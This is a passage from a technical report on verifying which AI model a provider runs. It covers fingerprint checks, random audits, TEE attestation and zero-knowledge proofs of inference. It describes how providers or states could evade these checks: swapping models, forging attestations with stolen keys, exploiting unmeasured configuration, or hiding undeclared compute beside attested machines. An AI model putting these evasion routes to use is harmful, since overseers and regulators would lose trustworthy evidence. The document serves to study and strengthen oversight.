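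The fingerprint also shows only that the right model processed the text, not that it generated it. A provider could generate the answer with a small model, run the large one over the finished text and store valid fingerprints. This would save money because processing text with the large model costs much less than generating it.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) closes much of this gap by checking the choice of tokens. Software chooses tokens at random using a generator that starts from a number called the seed. A verifier who knows the seed can work out which token the reference model would have picked at each position. An honest provider's tokens match except where rounding changes a close choice, while another model's tokens differ more often. The text itself is the evidence, so the provider stores nothing extra. About 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a 4-bit copy from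 the original almost perfectly, and a variant that compares compressed activations needed only two tokens. The provider must not be able to choose the seed afterwards, because it could then search for one that fits the text it has already sent.

### Checking part of the computation

TOPLOC and DiFR require the verifier to run the whole model. Other designs let the verifier check only a small part of the run, which can take much less computing power.

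*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a protocol in which the provider uses a Merkle tree to commit to every activation. The verifier picks a random value in the output, asks for the activations and weights that produced it, and repeats the calculation. It then picks one of those activations and checks it the same way, continuing layer by layer until it reaches the user's input.

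The verifier follows a path because checking isolated values didn't work well. A wrong model's activations tend to differ noticeably only in the late layers, so a check at a random place often passes. Following a path also ties the output to an input that the provider cannot change. The protocol assumes that two models whose outputs differ substantially must also differ in many of their activations. Anchuri and colleagues, who designed the protocol, call this assumption trace separation.

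Anchuri and colleagues tested the check on image classifiers and on Llama-2-7B. It detected the substitution whenever the two models behaved very differently. Attempts to forge activations that would fit the registered weights also failed. The provider's extra work took milliseconds, compared with minutes for a full cryptographic proof. The evidence is strongest against a provider that runs another existing model. A provider that runs the right model but alters a few numbers near the end could change a language model's answer while leaving most paths intact. The researchers leave that problem open.

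Refereed delegation uses two servers, at least one of which must be honest. Both run the model on the same input. If their answers differ, a referee asks each for a commitment to its state halfway through the computation. If those states match, the computations first differ in the second half, and otherwise in the first. The referee keeps halving the stretch that contains the first difference until a single step remains, then performs that step itself. A computation of a trillion steps takes about 40 rounds. The method works only if two honest servers get identical results, so they must do their calculations in exactly the same order. It also fails if both servers belong to the same dishonest provider.

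In *TensorCommitments*, Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) use commitments that preserve the layout of a model's activations, so opening selected parts takes little computation. The verifier doesn't need a graphics processor. For Llama-2-13B, the provider's extra work added 0.97% to the original run time, and checking took 12 milliseconds, or 0.12% of the run time. The method caught 96% of their simulated attacks, compared with 83% for TOPLOC. They designed many of those attacks to leave the last layer nearly unchanged, the case in which TOPLOC is weakest.

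To save effort, the verifier concentrates on the layers that affect the output most. A provider that knows this could cheat in the others, so Baser and colleagues add layers chosen at random. Suppose the verifier selects a particular layer in 20% of its audits and checks 50 of that layer's values. If a tenth of the layer's values are wrong, it will almost certainly find one. But each audit still has only about a 20% chance of catching the provider, because the verifier usually checks other layers.

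### How many answers to check

A provider that answers millions of questions a day cannot expect anyone to recompute every answer, but a checker can learn a lot by recomputing a fairly small random sample.

Let p be the share of answers that are bad, meaning that the registered model did not produce them. A randomly chosen answer is good with probability 1 − p. If the verifier checks n answers chosen independently, the probability that all of them are good is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of finding at least one bad answer is therefore

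```
P = 1 - (1 - p)^n
```

To reach a chosen P, the verifier needs n = log(1 − P) / log(1 − p) checks, rounded up. For a 99% chance of catching at least one bad answer:

| Share of bad answers | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 44 |
| 1% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 |
| 0.03% | 15,349 |
| 0.01% | 46,050 |

The formula does not include the total number of answers, so a service with a billion answers needs no more checks than one with a million. The 0.03% row uses the share of traffic that Anthropic expected its hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 to affect. An auditor who can recompute answers could find such a change with about 15,000 checks, if the change alters the computation enough for each check to detect it. The formula does not apply to tests of text alone, because those tests give a result for a whole batch and cannot show with certainty that any one answer is bad.

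Real checks can also miss bad answers. If each check detects a bad answer with probability d, the p in the formula becomes d × p. With d at one half and 0.1% of answers bad, the verifier needs 9,209 checks. False alarms matter even more at these low rates. If 0.1% of honest answers fail the check, 4,603 checks of an honest provider will produce between four and five failures on average, about as many as the verifier would expect from a provider that cheats on 0.1% of its answers. The verifier therefore needs a false alarm rate well below the rate of cheating it wants to find, and a procedure for interpreting failures.

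The formula holds only if the provider commits to its records before anyone draws the sample and cannot predict the sample. The same requirements apply to checks on parts of a single computation. In a simple arrangement, the provider publishes the root of a Merkle tree of the day's records, and the verifier then chooses record numbers with fresh randomness.

The list of records must also be complete and match what users received, because recomputing an accurate record does not show whether the user was sent a different answer.

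### The weights and the user's words

Recomputation is therefore practical, at least between parties who can share everything it requires. The verifier needs the model's weights and the exact text the user typed. Parties in different countries often can't share these, and the provider may have good reasons to withhold both.

If the weights are public, a foreign regulator needs only the committed records and enough hardware to recompute the outputs. If the weights are closed, the regulator also needs access to them, but they may be the company's most valuable property, and its government may not want them to leave the country. The hardware requirement is a further burden. Baser and colleagues measured 71 gigabytes of graphics memory for a verifier running TOPLOC on Llama-2-13B, and the most powerful models are far larger.

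Secrecy is still a problem when only part of a computation is checked. TensorCommitments assumes that a trusted party has published the model. The path-checking protocol hides most of the model in any one audit, but it reveals the weights and activations along each path, so thousands of audits would expose more and more of the model.

Sharing users' text with a regulator may also expose medical details, business plans or legal questions that the provider has promised, or is legally required, to keep private. A regulator could avoid this by submitting its own questions and asking only for records of those answers. But it would then learn nothing about the answers other people received, and the provider might recognise the regulator's questions and treat them differently.

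The regulator could instead let someone else do the recomputation, such as an auditor in the provider's country who is allowed to see both the weights and the text. The regulator would then have to trust the auditor's report. Rival states are unlikely to trust each other's auditors, so they might have to do the recomputation in a room that both sides guard.

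## Attestation by trusted hardware

With attestation, the hardware signs a statement of which software it had loaded, and the verifier checks that statement instead of repeating the computation. The verifier therefore needs neither the weights nor the user's text.

In a data centre, the TEE is usually a confidential virtual machine, which works like an ordinary rented server except that the processor encrypts its memory so that the data centre's operators cannot read it. Intel sells this feature as TDX and AMD as SEV-SNP, and NVIDIA's recent graphics processors (GPUs) have a matching confidential mode. According to a report by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, a TEE also disables debugging tools, which could otherwise be used to watch or alter a running program.

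### An attested request, step by step

Suppose Heron serves its registered model from a confidential virtual machine, and a regulator wants to send the model a question.

1. As the machine starts, each piece of software hashes the next piece before starting it. The hardware adds each hash to a register, a small store that software can extend but not overwrite. The new value is H(old value, new hash), so the final value depends on every piece and on their order.
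2. The GPU measures its own firmware and signs its own attestation. A program in the virtual machine checks this, and the two chips set up an encrypted link.
3. The virtual machine creates a pair of encryption keys, of which the private one never leaves it.
4. Heron's key server sends a nonce. The hardware signs a report that contains the register's value, the firmware versions, the nonce and a hash of the new public key. If the report is correct, the key server releases the key that decrypts the weights.
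5. The regulator's software sends its own nonce and gets a fresh report. It follows a chain of certificates from the signature to the chip maker's root key, checks the firmware for known flaws and compares the measurements with the published values.
6. If everything matches, the regulator's software encrypts the question with the machine's public key and sends it.

Both sides need the check to happen before the weights or the question arrive, because otherwise these would sit in a machine that nobody had verified, as Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. The verifier must also be able to withhold something when a check fails. Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, warns in its post *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that recording attestations where nobody looks has no effect on security.

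The published values in step 5 need confirmation from someone other than Heron. Ideally, anyone can compile the public source code and get an identical program with the same hash. Few programs allow this yet, so many developers use an outside build service that certifies which source code it compiled. Even then, the hash only identifies the program, so someone still has to read the code to find out what it does.

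### Where the model commitment enters

None of these steps necessarily identifies the model. The measurement covers the software that starts the server, but the server usually loads the weights later, as data. When Heron switched to 4-bit weights in May, its report might have changed very little:

| Part of the report | What it fixes | Does it change with the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up measurement | Firmware, operating system and serving software | No, if the software stays the same |
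| GPU attestation | The GPU's identity, firmware and confidential mode | No |
| Nonce | That the report is fresh | No, it changes with every request |
| Hash of the public key | Which machine can decrypt the question | No |
| Model commitment, if Heron adds it | Weights and deployment configuration | Yes |

Heron can include the commitment by putting it in a settings file that the start-up measurement covers. A small program then hashes the weights as they load and stops the machine if they don't match the commitment. Tinfoil, which sells private AI services, has a similar arrangement. Its start-up measurement covers the settings file, and a program that runs before everything else enforces the settings.

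The program must hash the weights in the form used to answer users. If it hashes 16-bit weights and the serving software then rounds them to 4 bits, the report describes different weights from the ones in use. Gloria Z also warns that a careless hashing scheme could give two different models the same hash, for example by leaving the order of the numbers unclear. Some serving programs can replace the weights while running, after the start-up measurement, so the measured software must either lack this function or record every use of it.

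The rest of the configuration is just as easy to leave out of the measurement. Before launching WhatsApp's Private Inference, which summarises users' messages inside TEEs, Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to examine it. The auditors found several flaws that undermined its privacy, and Meta fixed them. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) concludes that "every unmeasured input and missing validation can become a vulnerability". In a model service, any part of the deployment configuration could be such an input.

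The attestation must also link the answer to the model. The measured software can do this by signing a hash of the question, the answer and the model commitment together.

### Attesting a safety filter

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, attest each answer in this way to show which safety filter ran, instead of which model. They consider a developer who claims to run an AI agent behind a well-known filter but skips or alters the filter. The filter and the program around it are public, and the hardware measures both. The agent stays secret and is loaded into the TEE later. Every message to or from the agent passes through the measured program, which puts a hash of the question and answer into a fresh attestation.

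In tests on Amazon's cloud, the check caught every attempt to change the filter's code, the attestation or the answer. Attestation added about a tenth of a second per answer, and users could verify the attestation in five milliseconds. Running the agent and filter inside the TEE made them 34% slower on average. The TEE also needed much more memory, so its server cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for an ordinary server that could run the agent.

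The proof shows that the filter ran, but not that it classified messages correctly. One of the filters, Llama Guard 3, missed 46% of the unsafe messages in the test data, and 41% of the messages it flagged were safe. Because the filter is public, a dishonest developer can also test against it until harmful answers get through. Jin and colleagues therefore say that nobody should advertise the method as proof of safety.

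Llama Guard 3 ran outside the TEE, on a service that the measured program contacted over the internet. The attestation proved that the program sent each message to that service, but users had to trust the service to run the right filter model. Closing this gap would require running the filter inside a TEE too, with a separate commitment to its weights.

### Speed and size

Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's own calculations. The delays come from encrypting the data and commands that travel between chips. Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, compared the same server with the protection on and off in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. With protection on, a 229-billion-parameter model ran about 1.5% slower on four of NVIDIA's B200 GPUs and about 3% slower on eight. On eight GPUs, short answers of 256 tokens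 were about 14% slower, because exchanging encrypted data while the model reads the question takes up more of the total time.

The slowdown from protection depends more on software than on hardware. Sending one instruction to the GPU took 3.5 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, and ordinary serving software sends many instructions for every token. On a single GPU, such software lost 35% to 39% of its speed. Grouping the instructions and applying some patches cut the loss to under 1%.

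Results for the older H100 are less consistent. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) reports losses of 4% to 8%, while *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports 11.5% to 20.2% under load.

The largest models are a harder problem because their weights do not fit on one server. A server with eight B200 GPUs, each with 183 gigabytes of usable memory, holds about 1.5 terabytes. NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks the fast direct route between GPUs in different servers, so the data must travel through both servers' main processors. On the B200 server, the encrypted path between processor and GPU carried only about 10 gigabytes a second. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this would slow down a model. They expect a new standard for connecting devices securely to remove the detour, but their system did not yet have the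 hardware and software support it needs.

Large clusters also have more parts that can fail a check. According to the Trusted Computing Group, the biggest AI computers need almost all their components to be working, and one false alarm could lead operators to reject hardware worth millions. Operators will therefore need very reliable attestation before they let it shut down machines automatically.

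### Confidential services so far

Most companies that use TEEs for AI want to show that they can't read their customers' data. Evidence about the model is a by-product, and current services don't always provide it.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes early research on a design for Claude. Many AI chips don't fully support confidential computing, so Anthropic would put only a small loader program in a protected virtual machine. The loader decrypts the weights and the user's text, passes them to the chip and encrypts the answer. A separate security component measures the machine's start-up, and a key server releases the decryption keys only if the machine passes this check. The loader accepts only programs that several engineers have reviewed.

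With this design, Anthropic would still rely on its cloud providers to guard the building and to run the software that separates virtual machines. For the loader's attestation to serve as evidence about the model, the loader would also have to hash the weights it decrypts and include the hash in the attestation. Anthropic suggests two additions that would interest a regulator. Outsiders could run their own key servers, and the loader could run the model only with a signature from a safety classifier.

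The Canadian company Cohere added confidential computing to Model Vault, its service for business customers, on 16 September 2026 at no extra charge. The service uses Intel or AMD processors with NVIDIA GPUs. Cohere told Kerner (2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*) that every answer comes with an attestation report and that it plans to publish the serving software for auditors. Kerner could not establish whether the hardware is checked for each request or only when the machine starts. If it is checked only at startup, the report shows that the machine passed the check then, and the customer has to trust that the software has not changed since.

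OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference. Smaller companies such as Phala, NEAR AI and Venice already use it to attract customers, but Miller (2026) estimates in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that such providers handle at most 0.5% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models.

### Stolen attestation keys

An attestation is worthless if someone has copied the key that signs it, because whoever holds the key can sign a report about any software without running it or owning the chip.

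In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on current server processors that uses less than $1,000 of equipment. The Hacker News (2025) reported that it extracted secret keys from machines with Intel's and AMD's protections, including attestation keys from fully updated machines that still had trusted status. With these keys, an attacker could run AI software outside any TEE and still pass NVIDIA's attestation. A verifier therefore cannot treat the processor and the GPU as two independent safeguards, even though they have separate root keys.

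The attacks described in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) require physical access to the machine and control of its operating system. This gives some reassurance to a customer worried about outside thieves, since cloud companies guard their data centres well. *TEE Anchor* (2026) makes the same point. But it doesn't reassure a regulator who suspects the provider, because a provider with its own data centre already has the access it needs, and its guards keep the regulator out.

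Some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted the root secret behind the attestation keys of one generation of AMD server processors.

A chip maker can revoke a key it knows is stolen, and careful verifiers will then reject it. But a provider that copies a key from its own machine has no reason to tell the chip maker. Software updates also can't fix the weakness behind the 2025 attacks. *TEE Anchor* explains that a fix would require changes to the memory encryption inside the processor, so machines already in service remain vulnerable.

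Some providers withdrew the affected hardware. Phala, for example, stopped using Intel's older SGX technology after WireTap, another attack from 2025, extracted its attestation keys, which let the attackers forge reports. Phala moved to TDX and NVIDIA's confidential mode, both of which TEE.fail compromised. After TEE.fail, Phala (2025) told its customers that they were still protected but acknowledged that attestation alone does not prove where a workload runs.

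A leaked key also weakens past attestations, because a genuine old report can't be distinguished from a backdated forgery. A verifier who chose the nonce and kept a dated copy of the reply knows when it was signed, but not whether the chip or someone with a stolen key signed it. A public log of measurements can also supply the date, but it can't show who signed.

A partial remedy is a second statement about who has custody of the machine. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* distinguishes proof of custody, memory encryption and software measurement, which people often conflate. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation endorse the machines it is responsible for. The endorsement is useful to a regulator only if it comes from someone other than the provider under suspicion.

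### What auditors could confirm in November 2026

Over several months in 2026, the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to popular AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web address and fake login details for an empty cloud account (*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, 2026). If anyone tried the login, Dragos could tell which prompt they had read. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reported three breached providers, stolen prompts and services that kept customers' data despite instructions not to.

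In response, OpenRouter removed three providers and stopped listing 125 of its model connections as free of data retention, some only as a precaution. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) does not name the three providers. Miller believes one was Phala, which serves models only from TEEs. OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, but the traffic stopped after 11 November.

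According to Miller, the breached Phala server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers, and the attacker had also broken into a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. The hardware had not failed, and the TEE should have stopped the theft if used properly. An outside software developer had already reported that Phala's live traffic was passing through software in bypass mode, but the report did not prevent the breach. Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) describes an earlier flaw in the company's management software, found in June, that let an attacker add a malicious start-up script to some customers' confidential machines.

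Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker exploited SGLang, the open-source program that ran NEAR AI's models inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). NEAR AI had not set a password for SGLang's administrative functions, and a second flaw let outside requests reach them. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says that the attacker could run code on one server and could have watched confidential requests there. That access might also have let the attacker change the model's answers, and the start-up measurement would still have matched the published software.

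The app maker teemoon had nearly caught this. It reviewed every version of NEAR AI's published software from July onwards, dozens in all. In August it noted the missing password, and in September it noted that only one program separated the administrative functions from the internet. But it missed both the flaw in that program and the fact that one of the functions could run an attacker's code.

Another researcher, KTibow, found a weakness in Venice's encryption. Venice passes encrypted questions to a protected machine, along with the key that the machine should use to encrypt its answer. Nothing protected this key on the way, so someone at Venice could have swapped it for their own and read the answers. Volunteers had missed this weakness in four reviews of the same code since March, including one by Miller.

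Auditors can therefore use attestations and public code to identify the software a machine started with and sometimes spot a dangerous setting before anyone exploits it. But they can't be sure that the software has no flaws or that all the traffic goes through the protected machine. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these three services, from 2025, and of no programme that pays people to report flaws in it. More thorough audits would probably find more problems, as the WhatsApp audit did.

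Fake login details, by contrast, can expose a leak without the provider's help, but only if a thief uses them. A provider may therefore be leaking prompts even if no alarm goes off. Fake login details also test only privacy, and a provider that keeps every prompt secret could still answer with the wrong model.

### Chip makers and their governments

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, all headquartered in the United States, hold the root keys for most of these services. Each can certify that a signing key belongs to a genuine chip. An insider at one of them, or a government that could compel the company, could in principle certify a key for a chip that doesn't exist and use it to sign false reports.

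This risk is modest for a regulator mainly worried about a provider cutting corners to save money. Cohere, for example, agreed in September 2026 to merge with the German company Aleph Alpha and will have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. If it rents machines from an independent cloud company, it would need a software flaw, help from a chip maker or physical access to the machines to fake an attestation. A chip maker that helped would risk its reputation with every customer, and the provider would save only some computing costs. Producing the evidence also adds little cost, because many providers already run the hardware for privacy. The regulator can check the evidence without seeing the model's weights or anyone's questions.

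The regulator should check the reports itself. Cohere registers the expected measurements with a service run by Intel, which can confirm that a machine matches them when it starts. If the machine has an Intel processor, Intel both vouches for the chip and judges the result. Customers can check the reports with open-source tools instead, and the regulator could do the same with its own copy of the expected measurements. The regulator should also find out who made the chips. The Trusted Computing Group notes that cloud companies increasingly design their own, which removes the separation between chip maker and operator that makes collusion difficult.

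Attestation is a weaker safeguard when the suspect is a state. The Trusted Computing Group considers a government that forces a cloud company to install compromised software. Customers would still receive a valid hash, but they would learn nothing from it unless they could inspect the software it was computed from. An ally might accept this risk, or reduce it by requiring the code to be public.

Rival states have stronger reasons for doubt, which Gloria Z sets out in a post written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The post doesn't necessarily reflect the views of MIRI, which advocates an international agreement to restrict the development of superintelligence. Under such an agreement, the state under inspection has physical access to the chips and far more time and money than the 2025 attacks required. It may also have influence over a chip maker.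 The other side can't rule out a hidden weakness, because outsiders can't inspect how the makers design chips or create their keys. So China would have little reason to accept evidence that rests only on American companies' keys, and the United States would have the same objection to Chinese ones.

Another objection is that an attestation covers only one virtual machine, and better chips would not change this. The operator can start a second one beside it with a different model and no monitoring, so an inspector could receive valid attestations for all the declared work and never learn of the rest. Gloria Z considers a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second. If 1% of that capacity did undeclared work, it would reach the "strict threshold" in MIRI's proposed treaty, 10²⁴ operations, in under four months.

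Gloria Z still thinks that trusted execution environments (TEEs) are worth developing for agreements between states, since companies already have commercial reasons to fix many of the flaws. The hardest remaining problems are accounting for all the computing power and replacing trust in the chip makers. Several parties could share control of the keys, and open chip designs would let each side look for hidden weaknesses. Each side would still need assurance that the factory had followed the design. Some commercial products already contain open security components, but the processors and GPUs that run large models are closed. For now, rivals would need other evidence alongside attestation, or designs that don't require them to trust the same chips.

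## How a zero-knowledge proof of inference works

With a zero-knowledge proof, rival states would not have to agree on whose chips to trust. The prover sends a file along with the model's answer, and the verifier checks the file on any computer, without having the weights or running the model.

Computer scientists worked out the main ideas behind zero-knowledge proofs in the 1980s. Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, writes that a straightforward implementation would have needed trillions of years to prove even a very short computation. The methods became practical only in the past decade or so. They work because a random check of a calculation can take far less work than the calculation itself.

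### Checking a matrix product with a random vector

Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose A holds some activations, B holds some weights, and the prover says that their product is C:

```
A = | 1  2 |      B = | 5  6 |      C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |          | 7  8 |          | 43  50 |
```

Each entry of C combines a row of A with a column of B. The top-left entry, for example, is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19.

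Freivalds' check tests C without recomputing it. The verifier picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3, and multiplies B by them to get 5 × 2 + 6 × 3 = 28 and 7 × 2 + 8 × 3 = 38. Multiplying A by 28 and 38 gives 104 and 236. The verifier also multiplies C by 2 and 3, and again gets 104 and 236. If the prover had written 51 in place of 50 in C, the last number would have been 239 instead of 236.

A false C can still pass. If the prover changes the bottom row to 46 and 48, the last number is 46 × 2 + 48 × 3 = 236, as before. The prover can arrange this only if it knows the 2 and the 3 in advance, so the verifier must pick them after receiving C. If the verifier picks each number at random from 101 possible values, a false C passes with a probability of at most 1 in 101. A second check with fresh numbers reduces this to about 1 in 10,000.

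For matrices this small, the check takes twelve multiplications and computing the product takes only eight. But for matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, the check takes 75 million multiplications and ordinary matrix multiplication takes 125 billion.

Freivalds' check requires the verifier to have all three matrices, including the weights, but the sumcheck protocol does not. *Super Efficient IP for Matrix Multiplication* points out that the prover doesn't have to send the product matrix C.

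### The sumcheck protocol

Sumcheck lets a verifier confirm the sum of a formula's values over many inputs while evaluating the formula only once. It uses arithmetic modulo a prime number, which replaces each result with its remainder after division by the prime. Modulo 101, for example, 121 becomes 20. Mathematicians call this number system a finite field, and the usual rules of algebra still hold in it.

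Take the formula g(x, y) = 3xy + 2x + 5, where x and y can each be 0 or 1. Its four values are 5, 5, 7 and 10, and the prover claims that they add up to 27.

The prover first adds up the values of g over y only, leaving x as a variable, and sends the verifier the result, g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = 7x + 10. At x = 0 and x = 1 this message has the values 10 and 17, which add up to 27 as they should. The verifier then picks a random number for x, called a challenge. If the challenge is 4, the message gives 7 × 4 + 10 = 38, and the prover must now prove a new claim, that g(4, 0) + g(4, 1) = 38.

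Only y is left. The prover sends g(4, y) = 12y + 13, which is 13 at y = 0 and 25 at y = 1, for a sum of 38. The verifier picks 9 as the second challenge, and the prover's polynomial gives 12 × 9 + 13 = 121, or 20 modulo 101. Finally, the verifier calculates g(4, 9) directly from the formula for g, also gets 20, and accepts the claim.

Now suppose that the prover claims a sum of 28. It can't send 7x + 10, because those values add up to 27, so it has to send something false. The same challenges then lead to a different result:

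| Step | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed sum | 27 | 28 |
| First message | 7x + 10 | 8x + 10 |
| New claim after the challenge 4 | 38 | 42 |
| Second message | 12y + 13 | 16y + 13 |
| New claim after the challenge 9 | 121 = 20 | 157 = 56 |
| Verifier's own value of g(4, 9) | 20 | 20 |

The false messages pass every check except the last. The prover avoids detection only if a challenge lands where its false message and the true one have the same value. Both messages are straight lines, and two different straight lines meet at most once, so at most one of the 101 possible challenges helps the prover in each round. Over two rounds, its chance of avoiding detection is at most 2 in 101, or about 2%.

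The same reasoning works for formulas with higher powers. Two different formulas whose highest power is d (degree d) agree at no more than d points, so in a large field they differ almost everywhere (*SUMCHECK Quickie*, 2023). Each round removes one variable, so a sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds. With degree 3, a cheating prover's chance of going undetected is at most 30 × 3 divided by the size of the field.

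With only 101 numbers, this limit would be 89% and the check would be nearly worthless, so real systems use much larger fields. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system for open language models that draws these challenges from about 2 × 10³⁷ possible values, which lowers the limit to less than one in 10³⁵.

### Turning a transformer into equations

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, passes the text through many layers. Each layer consists mainly of matrix multiplications, with some simpler operations between them.

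To use sumcheck, the prover turns each matrix into a formula. If rows and columns are numbered from 0, the formula A(x, k) = 1 + 2x + k gives the entry in row x and column k of A, for all four entries. Similarly, B(k, y) = 5 + 2k + y and C(x, y) = 19 + 24x + 3y + 4xy.

These formulas also have values at other points. At x = 4 and y = 9, for example, C equals 286, or 84 modulo 101. Changing any entry of C would change its formula, and so its value at almost every point. The verifier can therefore ask for the value of C at one random point instead of the whole matrix.

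By the rule for multiplying matrices, this value must equal A(4, 0) × B(0, 9) + A(4, 1) × B(1, 9), which is 9 × 14 + 10 × 16 = 286. This is a sum over k, so sumcheck can handle it. The prover sends the polynomial 2k² + 32k + 126. The verifier confirms that its values at k = 0 and k = 1 add up to 286, then picks a challenge, say k = 3. Only two values remain to check, A(4, 3) = 12 and B(3, 9) = 20.

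A holds activations, which the previous layer produced, so the verifier checks that layer next, starting from the claim that A(4, 3) = 12. It works backward in this way from the model's answer to the input text, which it knows. The claims about weights, such as B(3, 9) = 20, still have to be checked.

Other operations don't fit a simple formula. Softmax, for example, uses the exponential function to turn a list of scores into shares that add up to one. Proof systems replace that function with a table of whole numbers, and look up each score by how far it is below the highest. Suppose the table gives 1,000 for a gap of 0, 368 for a gap of 1 and 135 for a gap of 2. Scores of 5, 4 and 3 then become 1,000, 368 and 135, and dividing each by their total of 1,503 gives shares of about 67%, 24% and 9%.

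The prover must show that every value it used is in the table. Suppose the table contains 1, 2 and 3, and the model used 2, 2 and 3. The prover commits to the values it used and to how often each table entry occurs. The verifier then picks a random Z and checks that

```
1/(Z-2) + 1/(Z-2) + 1/(Z-3)  =  0/(Z-1) + 2/(Z-2) + 1/(Z-3)
```

If the prover had used a 7, the left side would contain 1/(Z − 7). No choice of counts on the right could match that, except at a few unlucky values of Z. This method is called a lookup argument, and one equation can cover a huge number of lookups. To look up an input together with its output, the prover first combines the two into one number using another random challenge.

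Lookups can also prove that a number was rounded correctly. To divide 38 by 10 and round down, the prover supplies the quotient 3 and the remainder 8. The verifier checks that 10 × 3 + 8 = 38, and a lookup shows that the remainder is between 0 and 9. But a false quotient of 13 with a remainder of 9 would also pass, because 10 × 13 + 9 = 139, which equals 38 modulo 101. A second lookup must therefore show that the quotient is between 0 and 9, which keeps the total below 101. Solberg sets such limits for every operation in the model, since otherwise a prover could change the computation and still satisfy the equations.

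The proof must also cover how the software picks each token. If it always picks the highest-scoring one, lookups can show that no other token scored higher. As with recomputation, the prover can run the finished answer through the model in a single pass. Solberg also includes the rule for when the model stops generating. Without that rule, the first half of a genuine answer would pass as a complete one.

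### Committing to the weights

The verifier still has to check that B(3, 9) = 20 without seeing B. A polynomial commitment allows this. The prover fixes a formula in advance and can later prove its value at any point the verifier picks. With a plain hash commitment, the prover would have to reveal all the weights to open it.

Sable does this by repeatedly folding the list of weights in half. Our four weights are 5, 6, 7 and 8. The challenge for y was 9, so the prover combines 5 and 6 into (1 − 9) × 5 + 9 × 6 = 14, and 7 and 8 in the same way into 16. The challenge for k was 3, so the prover combines these results into (1 − 3) × 14 + 3 × 16 = 20, the value it claimed.

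The verifier can't repeat the folding for billions of weights, so it checks a random sample. If the prover committed to the bare weights, the verifier would almost certainly miss a single false one. The prover therefore encodes the weights first, treating them as the coefficients of a polynomial and listing the polynomial's values at twice as many points as there are weights. Changing one weight then changes more than half of the encoded list, so the verifier will almost certainly detect the change with a modest number of random checks. The prover publishes a Merkle root of the encoded list, so it can't alter entries once it knows which ones the verifier will check.

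This root is the part of the model commitment that covers the weights. Solberg requires the verifier to take both the root and a hash of the tables and other constants from a registry, never from the server that runs the model. A provider that could supply its own tables could alter the model's behaviour without changing any weights.

### Replacing the conversation with a hash

In the protocol so far, the verifier sends challenges and waits for replies. That would be awkward for a provider with millions of users. The proof would also convince only the verifier who picked the challenges, because others might suspect that the verifier and provider had agreed on them in advance.

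The Fiat-Shamir transformation removes the need for the prover and verifier to exchange messages. The prover hashes everything it has committed to and sent so far and uses the result as the next challenge. It can't predict the hash before it settles on a message, and if it changes the message, the challenge changes too. The resulting proof is a single file, so a regulator abroad can repeat the hashes and check the proof years later, and can pass it on to others.

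But the prover now computes its own challenges, so it can retry in private until it gets a lucky one. In the example modulo 101, this would take roughly a hundred attempts. Real systems have to remain safe against a prover that makes an enormous number of attempts. Solberg puts the chance that a single attempt succeeds, counting all parts of the proof, at about one in 10³¹. The chance of at least one success in 10¹⁹ attempts would be about one in a trillion.

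Even with hashing, the verifier needs to supply a nonce. When a model picks tokens at random, Solberg's system derives the seed partly from a nonce that the user supplies, so the provider can't choose the seed.

### Soundness, completeness and zero knowledge

Soundness means that a prover with a false claim will almost certainly fail to convince the verifier. Thaler's *A Crash Course on Fast Interactive Proofs* requires this even if the prover has unlimited computing power. The compact proofs used for AI models, strictly called arguments, offer a slightly weaker guarantee. Proofs of false claims that would pass verification exist, but finding one would take an infeasible amount of computation, for example because the prover would have to break the hash function.

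Soundness means that a regulator abroad can rely on a valid proof from a rival as much as one from an ally, regardless of who owns the data centre or made the chips. But the proof establishes only that the committed model gives this output for this input. Song notes that such a proof concerns a record of the computation, not which processor carried it out. So it doesn't show where or when the model ran, or what else was running in the same building.

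Completeness means that an honest prover can always produce a valid proof. Without it, a regulator can't tell whether a proof is missing because of cheating or a technical limit. For example, Solberg's integer version of a model has no defined result if certain intermediate numbers grow too large, so even an honest prover can't produce a proof. The regulator can confirm that this happened by running the model itself, but only if the weights are public. Each failure would also reveal something about the hidden numbers inside the model, so Song wants an honest service to fail on no more than about one answer in a million.

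Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing from the proof except that the claim is true. More precisely, the verifier could have produced something indistinguishable from the proof without knowing the secret. Lecture notes from MIT credit Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff with defining it in the mid-1980s. They realised that an ordinary written proof can't have this property, so they used randomised exchanges between a prover and a verifier.

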